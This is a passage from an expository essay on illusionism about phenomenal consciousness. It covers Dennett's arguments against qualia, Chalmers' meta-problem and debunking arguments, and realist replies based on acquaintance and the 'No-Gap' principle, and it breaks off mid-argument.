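They apply the same distinction to a real experiment by Kolers and von Grünau, who flashed a red spot and then a green one nearby. People reported a single spot that moved and abruptly turned green about halfway across. But the brain can't add the change to green until it has detected the green spot. On the Stalinesque account, the brain delays consciousness while it fills in the movement. On the Orwellian account, the person is briefly conscious of two stationary spots and immediately forgets them.

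Reaction times cannot decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. Suppose people press a button as soon as they experience red, and do so before the brain could have registered the green spot. An Orwellian will say that they must have been conscious of a stationary red spot, while a defender of the Stalinesque account will say that an unconscious process triggered the press. The two sides agree on what people report and what happens in the brain at each moment. They disagree only about which events are conscious, and Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "a difference that makes no difference".

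A realist doesn't have to believe in a Cartesian theatre, though. Experience might be spread across the brain and have no exact starting time, just as there may be no exact moment when someone falls asleep. Some questions about what a person experienced within a fifth of a second might then have no answer, even if there are plain facts about what they felt all afternoon. Realists can also hope that a well-supported theory of consciousness will eventually favour one account, even if no single experiment does.

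If there is no theatre, Dennett has to explain why there seems to be one. He compares consciousness to the "user illusion" of a computer screen. Frankish explains that files and folders on the screen correspond only loosely to what is inside the machine, but they let people control it without knowing how it works. Similarly, the items that people seem to find in their minds are simplified representations of events in the brain. The brain has no screen and no user looking at it, which raises the question of who is under the illusion. Dennett answers that the illusion consists in the judgments people make because the brain's subsystems have only limited access to one another.

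### The forest god

Dennett studies these judgments through heterophenomenology, which treats a report as evidence of what the person believes. *Consciousness Explained* illustrates the method with a story, summarised in Real Sciences' *Heterophenomenology*, about a tribe that worships a forest god called Feenoman. An anthropologist can accurately describe Feenoman as the tribe imagines him without deciding whether he exists. A psychologist can likewise record that Chase believes his coffee tastes the same as ever.

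In *Who's On First?*, Dennett admits that this neutrality can be a little creepy. If you burst into his laboratory to warn him of a fire, he would write down that you believe the building is on fire and ask what that is like for you. His method would likewise start by believing neither of the coffee tasters. Chalmers prefers a method that Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology, which would start by believing both, because it accepts reports as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them.

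Dennett holds that people have complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is happening inside them. On this view, Chase can't be mistaken about how the coffee seems to him, but he can be mistaken about what has changed. A realist may answer that "how the coffee seems" is just another phrase for the experience. Dennett uses it to mean the content of Chase's beliefs, and he and the realists disagree mainly about whether seeming is anything more than that.

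### More modest qualia

According to *Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018), many realists reply that Dennett refuted an exaggerated idea of qualia and left the ordinary one alone. Michael Tye, for example, calls intrinsic, nonrepresentational qualia a myth, but thinks it very difficult to deny that experiences have introspectable properties that characterise what it is like to have them.

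Dennett had anticipated this appeal to a modest definition of qualia. Sydney Shoemaker defined them as the qualitative or phenomenal features by which experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asks which features those are. Shoemaker doesn't mean physiological resemblances, because we can't introspect them. Two experiences may also be alike in making Dennett think about going to bed. He can introspect that, but it hardly seems to be a quale. Dennett suspects that the word "phenomenal" can exclude such cases only by bringing back the features of qualia that the modest definition was supposed to drop.

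Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, develops this suspicion into an argument, using three terms:

- **Classic qualia** are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective.
- **Diet qualia**, which weak illusionists accept, are what it is like to have an experience, with no commitment to those features.
- **Zero qualia** are whatever properties of an experience dispose a person to judge that it has classic qualia. Frankish later called these quasi-phenomenal properties.

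Realists might say that diet qualia only seem intrinsic and ineffable. If "seem" means that diet qualia dispose us to judge that they are intrinsic and ineffable, then they are just zero qualia, which even an illusionist accepts. If it means that there is some further felt appearance, we need to know what that appearance is, and Frankish can't find an answer that doesn't bring back classic qualia. He concludes that nothing phenomenal remains once we remove the special features.

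This argument is strongest against physicalists who claim to have explained felt qualities after explaining only our judgments about them. It is weaker against Schwitzgebel, who holds that the concept of phenomenal consciousness can't be broken down into simpler parts. On that view, Frankish is asking for a kind of definition that doesn't exist.

### Undetectable facts and present experience

Irvine and Sprevak revise Dennett's argument so that it would apply to diet qualia too. A surgeon operates on Lara while she sleeps, and when she wakes, things that used to look blue look yellow. She can't tell by introspection whether her qualia or her memories have changed, and brain scans won't help unless she knows whether qualia arise before or after the brain accesses memory. They first conclude that Lara doesn't know which quale she has. They then argue that if nothing could reveal which one she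 has, qualia play no detectable role and we should stop believing in them.

The obvious objection to the second step is that something can be true even if nobody can find it out. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he crossed the Rubicon, but there was some number. Irvine and Sprevak say that a realist can insist on undetectable qualia, but that this looks more like dogma than a reasoned view. The comparison with hairs is imperfect, because we know what counting them would have involved, whereas it is hard to say what would count as checking Lara's qualia. This difference is a reason to think that belief in qualia is idle, but it does not show that the belief is false.

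Irvine and Sprevak also raise a problem for the first step. Lara is comparing today with yesterday, but a person looking at a mountain can see green grass, grey rock and blue sky at once, and seems able to tell that they look different without remembering anything. Even if this comparison takes a moment and so needs a little memory, that seems a poor reason to deny that the person has any knowledge of their present experience. Dennett would say that the person can tell the colours apart, but that this ability is functional and doesn't require qualia. He may be right, but the coffee taster thought experiment can't establish it, because it is about what people know of changes over time.

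Dennett's cases give good reason to think that the traditional concept of qualia is incoherent. Shabasson makes a broader claim, arguing that four realist pictures of phenomenal consciousness are all conceptually incoherent. But people can have an incoherent idea of something real. If the anthropologists found a hermit whose deeds had inspired most of the stories about Feenoman, they could say either that Feenoman doesn't exist or that he exists but isn't a god.

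Dennett recognises that this is partly a choice about words. He notes that biologists could have kept the term "élan vital", or vital force, as a name for DNA, but he thinks this would have been foolish because the term has misleading associations. He recommends dropping "qualia" for the same reason, and says it is better "tactically" to say that there are none. A realist can agree to drop the word and still ask what Chase and Sanborn were both trying to describe about the coffee.

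## The argument from how our beliefs about experience are caused

Dennett's thought experiments cast doubt on how accurately people describe their experiences. Illusionists also ask why people believe they have phenomenal properties. If the causes of this belief have nothing to do with phenomenal properties, the belief may be no better supported than a superstition.

The puzzle behind this argument comes from Chalmers, an opponent of illusionism. In *The Conscious Mind*, he imagines his zombie twin, a physical duplicate of him who lacks consciousness. The twin writes chapters about the mysteries of consciousness, professes a love of deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists, who are right about his world. He even laments the fate of his own imagined zombie twin. Since the twin's world is purely physical, there must be a physical explanation of why he says these things.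 That explanation doesn't involve consciousness, and it also applies to Chalmers.

Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. By "judgment" he means the functional part of a belief, including the disposition to say certain things, which he and his zombie twin share. When someone looks at a red book, it isn't very troubling if we can explain the judgment "That's red" without mentioning phenomenal redness, because the judgment is about the book. It is much stranger if phenomenal redness plays no part in explaining why the person says "I'm having a red sensation", or why philosophers say sensations are mysterious.

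The paradox results from four claims, all of which Chalmers accepts:

1. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The physical facts logically settle which judgments people make about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not logically settle whether anyone is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

If the first three claims are true, we can explain people's judgments about consciousness without implying that anyone is conscious, which makes it hard to see how the fourth can be true. Functionalists avoid the paradox by rejecting claim 3. The physicist Avshalom Elitzur rejects claim 1 and holds that non-physical consciousness acts on the brain. Illusionists reject claim 4 when "conscious" means phenomenally conscious.

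Chalmers argues that the same reasoning does not make memory irrelevant, even though a neuroscientist could explain what people do without using the word "memory". He says a full description of the brain implies the facts about memory, just as describing a man as unmarried implies that he is a bachelor, but he thinks no description of the brain implies that anyone has experiences.

### The meta-problem

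In 2018, Chalmers turned the puzzle into a research programme. The meta-problem is the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. It is one of the "easy" problems because it involves explaining behaviour, such as saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical".

Chalmers requires a "topic-neutral" solution, which means that it can't mention consciousness, qualia or anything similar. Otherwise we could say that people find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it is. That may be true, but explaining the judgment would then require explaining consciousness, and the easy problem would become a hard one again.

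What needs explaining is a set of dispositions to make certain judgments, which Chalmers calls problem intuitions. He divides the main ones into four classes:

- **Explanatory intuitions** are that consciousness is hard to explain, for example because an account of everything the brain does would leave it out.
- **Metaphysical intuitions** are that consciousness is non-physical, or that it is a simple and fundamental part of the world.
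- **Knowledge intuitions** are that we know our own experience in a special way, as Mary seems to when she first sees red, and that it is hard to know what experience is like for other people or for bats.
- **Modal intuitions** concern what is possible, for example that a zombie could exist or that you might see red where someone else sees green.

An ordinary report such as "I'm in pain" is not a problem intuition, because it doesn't suggest that pain is mysterious. Chalmers considers the explanatory and metaphysical intuitions the most central. He assumes that many people share the problem intuitions, but says this needs testing. A complete solution would also explain why some people reject them all on reflection, and why introspection makes some mental states seem more mysterious than others. For example, people can introspect their belief that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't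 usually puzzle them as pain does.

Papineau (2019), who is not an illusionist, agrees in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* that explaining the intuitions is the key to a satisfactory account of consciousness. But he complains that Chalmers still puts too much emphasis on the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts, which Papineau thinks was never a plausible source of the intuitions.

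### The debunking argument

If scientists solve the meta-problem, they will be able to explain why people believe in phenomenal consciousness without assuming that it exists. Chalmers, who doesn't accept the debunking argument, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If our beliefs about something have a correct explanation that is independent of it, those beliefs are not justified.
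3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers have used similar arguments against belief in God and in objective moral truths. Suppose investigators can trace every UFO report in a town to a weather balloon and a popular film. The reports are then no longer evidence that an alien craft visited, though one still may have. Our belief in stars is different, because the stars themselves help explain why we have it.

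Frankish argues that if consciousness is non-physical, our belief in it is like the belief in UFOs. Even most opponents of physicalism accept that physical causes explain everything people say about their experiences. Chalmers had already compared the belief in consciousness to beliefs in gods and UFOs in 1996, and replied that those beliefs may well be false, whereas we know that we are conscious. But the argument is meant to show that we don't know this, so Chalmers needs to explain how we could know it.

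Nobody yet has the explanation that the first premise describes. But anyone who believes that all human behaviour has physical causes should expect one to exist, at least for what people say.

### What "independent" means

A careless version of the debunking argument would imply that even our beliefs about furniture are unjustified. When you look at a table, a neuroscientist could in principle explain your belief that it is there by describing only your brain, and the same brain events could occur if you were hallucinating. Chalmers therefore distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can be independent of the thing a belief is about. The table below applies them to this perceptual belief and to beliefs about consciousness, assuming that consciousness is non-physical and has no effects.

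| Kind of independence | What it means | Belief about a table you see | Belief about consciousness with no effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The explanation does not mention the thing | Yes | Yes |
| Modal | The events in the explanation could occur without the thing | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | The thing plays no part in causing those events | No | Yes |
| Constitutive | The thing is not made of those events or any part of them | Yes | Yes, unless it is part of the belief |

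Your belief that there is a table in front of you is justified because the table helps to cause it. Chalmers concludes that the second premise is plausible only if "independent" includes causal independence, and perhaps constitutive independence as well. But solving the meta-problem would guarantee only descriptive independence, to which those who think zombies are possible would add modal independence.

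The argument therefore works best against epiphenomenalists, who think that experience has no effects. It is weaker against dualists who think that experience acts on the brain, and against Russellian monists, who can say that experience is the hidden nature of the physical processes that produce our judgments. Chalmers thinks realists should try to develop a view of this kind, though he admits that it is far from clear how experience could play the right role.

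### Justification without causes

A dualist can also deny that a belief about experience must be caused by experience to be justified. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers holds that having a red experience itself justifies your belief that you are having one, because you are acquainted with the experience. He also argues that the experience is part of the belief. Your zombie twin would share your judgment but not your whole belief, so an explanation that covers both of you would leave part of your belief unexplained.

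In a reply to the philosopher Tim Bayne, Chalmers rejects the alternative view that beliefs about experience are justified because the laws of nature reliably connect them with experiences. He argues that we could never be certain that the connection held, whereas we are certain that we are conscious. Bayne objects that acquaintance can't provide certainty either.

In *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, Maung (2023) argues that the debunking argument could never show that experience is unreal. Explaining how someone came to hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, and assuming that it does is the genetic fallacy. Maung imagines being desperately thirsty in a desert and coming to believe, through wishful thinking, that there is water ahead. There happens to be water, so the belief is true. But it would have been justified only if the water had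 helped to cause it, for example because Maung had seen it on an earlier visit.

Maung concludes that the most defensible argument for illusionism is Chalmers's old paradox, which concerns only whether our judgments about experience are justified. His solution also relies on acquaintance. A house is one of the causes of your judgment that it has an interesting history. But when you attend to an experience and judge that it is vivid, the judgment contains the experience, so the experience doesn't have to cause the judgment.

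Maung is right that an unjustified belief may be true. But a thirsty walker who learns that their belief came from wishful thinking should stop relying on it until they can look. A realist will say that we have already looked at our experience. An illusionist will answer that a zombie would say the same, and the disagreement then depends on whether we are directly acquainted with our experience.

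Chalmers concedes that appealing to acquaintance leaves something uncomfortable, and offers a second argument that brings this out:

1. Some explanation of our intuitions about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and the intuitions are correct, they are correct by coincidence.
3. They are not correct by coincidence.
4. So they are not correct.

This coincidence argument is about intuitions that zombies would share, so saying that our beliefs contain something extra, or that acquaintance justifies them, doesn't answer it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2008 that if experience has no effects, the physical Chalmers writes about consciousness for no valid reason, and his papers "just happen to be perfectly right".

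A dualist can say that laws of nature match experiences to the right brain processes, but then it seems lucky that we have those laws and not laws that would have made us zombies. Hedda Hassel Mørch has suggested that experiences have causal powers by their nature, so that nothing else could play the same role, which would remove the luck. *Consciousness and Coincidence* (Pautz 2020) questions how Chalmers formulates the problem of luck, offers another formulation, and considers illusionism as one possible response.

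### If experience is a brain state

Conventional physicalists have a simpler reply. If pain is a brain state, then a neuroscientist who cites that state to explain why someone complains of pain has cited the pain, just as someone who explains a flood by the movement of H2O molecules has cited the movement of water.

In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) uses this point to reject the first premise of the debunking argument. If we describe people's beliefs in phenomenal terms, no explanation that leaves out experience will seem adequate. If we describe them in neuroscientific terms, neuroscientists may one day explain them, but Balog expects that explanation to include experience under a neuroscientific name.

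That leaves explanations in topic-neutral terms, which Balog thinks are bound to fail. She imagines yogis who can think about some of their own brain states simply by having them, as we can think about a pain. The yogis find nothing special about these states and admit that they don't know what the states are. Balog argues that a topic-neutral description of how we think about pain would also fit how the yogis think about their brain states, so it couldn't explain why only we are puzzled.

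This example is less convincing than her main point. The yogis don't say what we say, so if physical causes explain speech, some physical difference between their brains and ours must account for this. Balog could answer that the difference is that we are thinking about conscious states, which neuroscientists would describe in other words. But then she is relying on experiences being identical to brain states, and the example adds little to her argument.

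In 1996, Chalmers argued that identifying experience with a brain state doesn't remove the paradox. Experience would then have effects, but zombies would still be conceivable, and we could still explain what people say without implying that they have experiences. This may leave physicalists with a puzzle about explanation, but Chalmers's later example of the table suggests that the puzzle doesn't make their beliefs unjustified. Frankish directs the debunking argument only at the view that consciousness is non-physical.

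### Anomalies and representational zombies

Frankish has another argument meant to work against physicalists. He claims that when something appears anomalous, that is evidence it is an illusion. If a property resists physical explanation, or if people can detect it only from a certain perspective, the simplest explanation is that it isn't there. For example, the psychologist Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks like a solid but impossible triangle from exactly the right angle. Someone who had seen it only from that angle should suspect an illusion before revising their beliefs about geometry.

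Dualists cite the explanatory gap, the conceivability of zombies and Mary's apparent discovery as evidence that physicalism is false. Frankish thinks these considerations support illusionism at least as well, because they all make phenomenal properties look anomalous.

But some anomalies are real. Chalmers points out that physicists once gave up a simple mechanical picture of the world and accepted electromagnetic fields, because the old picture couldn't explain what they observed. Experience might likewise be consistent with physics without following from it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because fields explain how magnets and currents behave, which anyone can check. On Chalmers's view, we don't need experience to explain any physical event, so the only evidence for it comes from introspection.

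Frankish's argument requires at least a remote possibility that we are wrong to think we have phenomenal properties. To show that we could be wrong, he describes a "representational zombie", which has phenomenal properties but doesn't represent them to itself. If such a creature had a toothache with all the awfulness that realists ascribe to pain, it couldn't notice the awfulness, complain about it, remember it or go to the dentist because of it. Frankish concludes that phenomenal properties, physical or not, could affect our thoughts and feelings only if our minds represented them. But representations can be inaccurate, and we can't check introspection by introspecting again. When scientists examine the brain from outside, they find nothing that looks like a felt quality.

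An ordinary zombie has the representations but not the phenomenal properties, and it behaves exactly as we do, so the properties can seem to contribute nothing. A realist can reply that the representational zombie, which has the properties without the representations, would still be in pain. Maung similarly thinks that newborn babies have experiences before they can form any judgments about them. But a baby in pain cries, whereas an awful toothache wouldn't even upset the representational zombie. Realists who believe in acquaintance will also deny that we are aware of experience only through representations.

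Frankish thinks that if we could be wrong in believing that phenomenal properties are real, we should infer from the anomalies that we are wrong. In *Not Disillusioned*, he treats this partly as a research policy. He thinks that while the neuroscience of consciousness is still rudimentary, it is rational not to trust the intuition that these properties are real, and to see how far illusionists can get without relying on it.

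Balog attributes the same anomalies to phenomenal concepts. She notes that illusionists often accept the dualists' claim that whatever is conceivable is possible, but reverse the zombie argument by reasoning that if physicalism is true and zombies are possible, then nobody has phenomenal properties. Balog finds it far more plausible that the claim about conceivability is wrong. The argument from anomalies doesn't depend on that claim, but Frankish still has to show that his explanation of the anomalies is better than hers.

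### Is conventional physicalism stable?

Frankish doubts that a view like Balog's can avoid becoming illusionism. He thinks physicalists who say they have explained phenomenal properties have usually explained only why people believe in them. According to one theory, for example, an experience has a felt quality because the brain perceives its own sensory states. Frankish accepts that a brain that did this might well judge that its states had an intrinsic quality. But this would explain the judgment without showing that the quality is real, and that is the kind of explanation an illusionist would want.

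He makes a similar objection to physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts. If we thought of a pain only as "something going on in me", we could easily believe that it was a brain state. We find this hard to believe because we think of pain as having a feel. The physicalist must therefore either explain how the feel can be physical or admit that the concept misrepresents the brain state.

In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees that physicalism implies illusionism. He argues that we learn what phenomenal redness is supposed to be by contrasting it with the redness of a flower. The flower's redness is there for everyone, while phenomenal redness exists only for the person having the experience. He thinks that because we conceive of phenomenal properties in direct opposition to physical ones, trying to identify the two is like trying to show that our ideas of a square and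 a circle are ideas of the same thing.

Chalmers agrees that only strong illusionism would dissolve the hard problem, but for a different reason. Even if a physicalist denies that pain is private, intrinsic or ineffable, we can still ask why there is something it is like to be in pain.

Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, objects that illusionists inflate the concept of consciousness by including a dubious property, such as being irreducible or impossible to doubt, and then deny that anything fits the concept. This is a good reply to Tartaglia, whose argument depends on a concept of consciousness that is opposed to the physical. It is less effective against Chalmers, who assumes only that there is something it is like to be us. Physicalists can answer Chalmers, as Balog does, by denying that the explanatory gap is a gap in nature. Frankish concedes that physicalists can take this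 position, but says that some people may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". That preference is a reason to find conventional physicalism unsatisfying, but it doesn't prove that the view fails.

Tartaglia is an illusionist, but he rejects physicalism, partly because he thinks physicalist illusionists undermine their own evidence. If you close your eyes and seem to see a vivid red patch, the physicalist illusionist says that you are only judging that there is such a patch, and that nothing like it exists in your brain or anywhere else. Tartaglia infers that you have no rational basis for the judgment, even if a neuroscientist can explain what caused it. He thinks this should make illusionists worry about physics, because people developed physics on the basis of conscious experience. Similarly, if scholars discovered that a book central to a thousand years of Egyptology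 was completely unreliable, they would have to reconsider what they knew about ancient Egypt.

An illusionist can reply that a physicist reading a thermometer needs accurate information about the thermometer, not about the felt quality of seeing it. Tartaglia anticipates this reply and argues that we are aware of our experiences only through their supposedly phenomenal aspects, so that even the shape we seem to see belongs to the illusion. But a camera can record the thermometer's reading without phenomenal properties, so it isn't clear why a person would need them to read the thermometer correctly.

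### What a theory of consciousness has to explain

Realists can reduce the appearance of coincidence by showing that whatever makes us conscious also makes us say that we are. Chalmers turns this into a test for theories of consciousness, which he calls the meta-problem challenge. If a theory identifies some mechanism as the basis of consciousness, its defenders should explain how that mechanism plays a central role in producing our judgments about consciousness, because it would be very strange if the two had little to do with each other.

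Chalmers thinks several well-known theories have trouble with this. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information in a certain way. But the theory also implies that, for any highly integrated system, a simulation with no integrated information could perform the same computations. The simulation would make the same reports and be just as puzzled about consciousness, in the functional sense, so integrated information doesn't seem to explain the reports. Theories on which only biological brains can be conscious face a similar difficulty if a silicon duplicate would say everything we say.

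Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when it is available to many systems in the brain at once. This partly explains people's reports about their experience, since people can probably report only information that is widely available. But it doesn't explain why people find consciousness mysterious. Higher-order theorists, who hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, also have to explain why such a thought would make the state seem puzzling.

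The challenge is also awkward for philosophers who think that "pain" and "conscious" mean something functional. Thomas Nagel complained in 1970 that if David Armstrong's version of this view were right, it would be a complete mystery why anyone had ever worried about whether other people have minds. Chalmers similarly argues that if our ordinary concept of consciousness were functional, we would expect people to find the hard problem no more troubling than the easy ones. He thinks illusionists should therefore accept that the ordinary concept is not functional, and say that nothing fits it.

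## The objection that experience cannot be an illusion

Illusionists say that nothing fits the ordinary concept of consciousness, but many philosophers think each of us has conclusive evidence that something does. Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* invites readers to try doubting that a toothache is real while they have one. It is hard to see how you could be wrong that it hurts, even if you are wrong about which tooth is rotten. This evidence doesn't depend on a thought experiment or a theory of what causes beliefs. If it is as strong as it seems, it outweighs every argument for illusionism.

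### Experience as a datum

Chemists could drop phlogiston because they had introduced it only to explain other things. Chalmers, however, counts experience itself among the data to be explained, since nobody infers the pain of a toothache to explain why people groan. Realists can grant that illusionism would be the simpler view if judgments, reports and reactions were the only data, but they think it achieves this simplicity by ignoring the most important datum, experience.

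Frankish replies that this objection conflates two claims, that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and that they do have them. Illusionists accept the first and deny the second. They can also say that phenomenal properties exist as "intentional objects", which are things that people represent, whether or not they are real. Suppose Lucy comes out of a performance of *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking. She is talking about a fictional agony, since there was no real anguish on stage and the actor's words and gestures weren't heartbreaking in themselves. Frankish thinks that everyday talk about how experiences feel is similar, except that most people are like theatregoers who take the play for real. *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Frankish, compares illusionism with a psychological theory of why people believe in ghosts. It is unsurprising on such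 a theory that people talk about ghosts, and illusionism likewise predicts that people will find it natural to talk about the qualities of their experience.

Frankish also holds that any observation report can be wrong, including a report about one's own mind. Realists who treat experience as a datum that no theory could overturn must therefore claim a kind of access to it that rules out error. Philip Goff objects that scientists don't need to be certain of their data. Frankish agrees, but says that realists who argue this way have conceded that a theory could override introspection, and that illusionists will be happy to debate on those terms.

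Goff's more modest position may be stronger than this reply suggests. A realist who claims only that introspection is very good evidence doesn't have to prove that it is infallible. The illusionist then has to show that introspection is probably, not just possibly, wrong about something that is happening now and has the person's full attention.

Martine Nida-Rümelin tries to identify the datum without relying on any theory. She points to examples, such as suffering pain and feeling sad, and refers to whatever feature they share. Frankish replies, much as he does to Schwitzgebel's definition by examples, that the shared feature may be having introspective representations that create the illusion of contact with some intrinsic quality. The datum that both sides accept therefore has too little content to refute illusionism.

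### Two meanings of "seems"

A straight stick can look bent in water because its appearance can differ from its actual shape. Pain doesn't seem to allow such a difference between appearance and reality. Kripke argued that anything that feels like pain is pain, and John Searle wrote in 1997 that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". If that is right, an experience that seems to have a felt quality has one, and illusionism is false.

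Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls this principle "No-Gap" and distinguishes two senses of "appears." Pain appears to you in the phenomenal sense when a painful feel is present, and in the epistemic sense when you are disposed to judge that one is present. No-Gap is trivially true in the phenomenal sense, since a feel can't be present without being there. But illusionists say that nothing appears in that sense. They mean that people are disposed to judge that something does, and such a judgment can be mistaken.

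The slogan therefore doesn't refute illusionism by itself, because it works only if "seems" already means what the realist takes it to mean. But the illusionist may still be wrong about how a toothache seems. Someone who says "it seems to hurt" would not normally accept "I am disposed to judge that it hurts" as a paraphrase. Frankish concedes that illusionists need a theory of how a brain could represent a feel without having one, and that this will be a major challenge. He regards this as a separate task, which the slogan doesn't make harder.

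Beghetto describes the result as an impasse, since No-Gap and the possibility of illusionism rule each other out. She thinks the illusionist has the advantage, because a sceptic only has to show that illusionism is possible, whereas the realist needs a proof. But a realist who finds illusionism incoherent will not grant that it is possible. Being able to state a view without an obvious contradiction is a weak test of possibility, as the debate about zombies showed.

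Another version of this intuition is that if you doubt there is a green patch in front of you, you can still say that there seems to be one. You can't then retreat further and say that there seems to seem to be one, so how things seem to you must be beyond doubt. Frankish agrees that we treat sincere reports of experience as authoritative and have no everyday way to correct them. But he doubts that this is because people have infallible knowledge of an inner quality. He borrows Dennett's comparison with a storyteller's authority over a story. Nobody can correct a novelist about the colour of the hero's coat, because the novelist invents the colour rather than observing it.

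### The illusion as an experience

Galen Strawson argues that illusionism refutes itself. In a 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books, he asks the reader to imagine being hypnotised to feel intense pain. Someone might call the pain illusory because there is no injury, but the hypnotised person is really suffering. Strawson concludes that any illusion of experience is itself an experience.

In his reply, also in The New York Review of Books, Dennett denies ever saying that there only seems to be conscious experience. He says there is no conscious experience in the sense that Strawson insists on. For Dennett, the illusion is that we are directly acquainted with special properties called qualia. The hypnosis example shows that someone can be in pain without being injured. Illusionists agree, since the hypnotised person has all the distress and aversion that make up pain in the functional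 sense, so the example doesn't settle whether we are directly acquainted with qualia.

A more careful version of the objection concerns how the illusion works. To make you think you are having an experience with a greenish feel, introspection would apparently have to present that feel in a greenish way. This presentation would then have a greenish feel of its own. If the illusionist says this second feel is also an illusion, something must present it too, and so on without end.

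Frankish stops the regress at the start by denying that the introspective representation has any feel. The word "green" can stand for green without being green, and he thinks that what an introspective representation stands for depends on its causes or its role in the mind. Derk Pereboom thinks this denies too much. He accepts that the representation appears to have a feel but says this appearance is a further illusion. According to Frankish, Pereboom doesn't think this leads to a regress, because he sees no reason to suppose that we represent the second appearance in the same way.

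Frankish agrees that the regress isn't serious. He adds that mental states seem to have phenomenal properties only when a person introspects them, and people can manage only so many layers of introspection. But he finds Pereboom's proposal puzzling, because it isn't clear why a representation of an experience should feel like the experience. He suspects that this second feel comes from assumptions people bring to introspection, which lead them to picture an illusory pain as containing a real one.

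Either answer stops the regress but leaves open what the illusion consists of. Jesse Prinz argues that it can't consist of beliefs, because experience is more fine-grained than belief. Someone looking at a sunset sees many more shades than they have concepts for. Frankish suggests that introspection might get its detail from the senses. A person could represent a feel as "the phenomenal property with this content", where "this" refers to a detailed visual state that is not itself phenomenal. He admits that this is "hand-waving" but thinks it is enough to show that the problem can't be declared insoluble in advance.

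Some philosophers make the more radical objection that thought is itself a form of phenomenal consciousness. If they are right, nothing could misrepresent itself as conscious without being conscious, and illusionism is self-contradictory. Illusionists must therefore assume that a brain can represent things without phenomenal consciousness. This assumption is not unusual, since psychologists also make it when they explain behaviour by unconscious perception.

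### Who is being fooled?

An illusion requires someone who is deceived. Dennett argued that there is no inner theatre where a spectator watches the contents of the mind, so it is fair to ask who the illusion deceives.

Frankish answers that the audience for the illusion is the whole person, or at least the whole central nervous system. Introspection no more needs an inner observer than vision does. Once the brain has represented one of its own sensory states as having a felt quality, different systems can respond to that representation. One might store a memory of it, while another produces the words "what a gorgeous red". None of these systems needs to be conscious or even intelligent. Frankish also suggests that there could be many small shows instead of a single one, like fringe events around a town.

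This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that being fooled requires a little person inside the head. Strawson could accept it and say that the whole person is a conscious audience, because there is something it is like to be fooled. He would then be repeating his claim that the illusion is an experience, so the question about the audience adds little to that claim.

### Acquaintance and its price

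Realists can best defend No-Gap by explaining why error about experience is impossible. Perception depends on a chain of causes, and something can go wrong at each step. Realists such as Chalmers say that acquaintance involves no such chain. Chalmers describes acquaintance as a basic relation between a subject and a property, and holds that anyone who has a phenomenal property is automatically acquainted with it.

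Frankish thinks acquaintance would protect the datum, but only as knowledge that had no effect on anything you said or did. As he argued with his representational zombie, you can complain about a toothache or remember it only if you represent it, and representations can be wrong. The certainty that acquaintance provides therefore can't extend to what you tell your dentist or to your own later thoughts.

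Chalmers holds that a belief about a present experience contains that experience. This may help explain certainty in present thoughts, because the belief is then not separate from the experience it is about. It doesn't help with speech or memory, since a zombie would say the same words to the dentist. A realist could accept this and say that each person has conclusive evidence about their own case that they can't share. That is consistent, but it means that no written defence of acquaintance can give that evidence to its readers.

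Dennett's coffee tasters raise a further difficulty. Frankish argues that acquaintance with a feel would not acquaint us with our reactions to it. If those reactions change only our judgments about the feel, then we could regularly be wrong about what an experience is like, which acquaintance was supposed to rule out.

Frankish also asks who is acquainted with the feel. In cognitive science, information is available to a person when many systems in the brain can use it, and that requires the brain to represent it. Acquaintance seems to need a subject that exists before any of this processing. Such a subject would have what Frankish calls "intrinsic subjectivity", an inner dimension that a thing has simply because of what it is. We could imagine a stone having it. But introspective mechanisms produce people's descriptions of their experience, and could do so whether or not there was any intrinsic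 subjectivity. Frankish thinks this is a reason to explore whether introspection invented the idea, though he grants that the idea may be coherent.

Prinz proposes a less demanding kind of acquaintance for physicalists, in which the brain states that make up experience reveal themselves directly because they are accessible to higher cognition. These states represent the world, so nothing further has to represent them. They also inform us about the subjective way in which they present the world, for example by dividing the spectrum into bands of colour. Frankish doubts that access to a representation tells you anything about its intrinsic nature. Reading a map, for example, tells you about the town but not about what the ink is made of.

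### Introspection without concepts

Beghetto considers a more detailed defence of infallibility by the philosopher Anna Giustina, who distinguishes two kinds of introspection. In reflective introspection, you classify an experience, for instance by judging that it is a pain. In primitive introspection, you are aware of the experience without applying any concept or making any judgment. Giustina argues that primitive introspection must exist, because people acquire the concept of a particular feel by being aware of that feel. If awareness always required the concept, nobody could acquire it. She suggests that introspective errors may always come from misapplying concepts, in which case primitive introspection would be immune to error.

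Beghetto tests this with a story Pereboom took from Christopher Hill. Some students blindfold a freshman and tell him a knife is about to touch his skin. They touch him with an icicle instead, and he screams because he thinks he is in pain. Giustina can say that he felt cold all along and misjudged it. An illusionist will reply that this assumes he had a feeling of cold as well as a judgment, when there was only the judgment.

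The story shows at most that people can mistake one feeling for another. Beghetto argues that if we can be wrong about which feeling we have, we might also be wrong to think we have any. That is a large step, because someone who mistakes a wolf for a dog has still seen an animal, and the mistake gives them little reason to suspect that nothing was there.

Beghetto's main argument is a dilemma about what "infallible" means:

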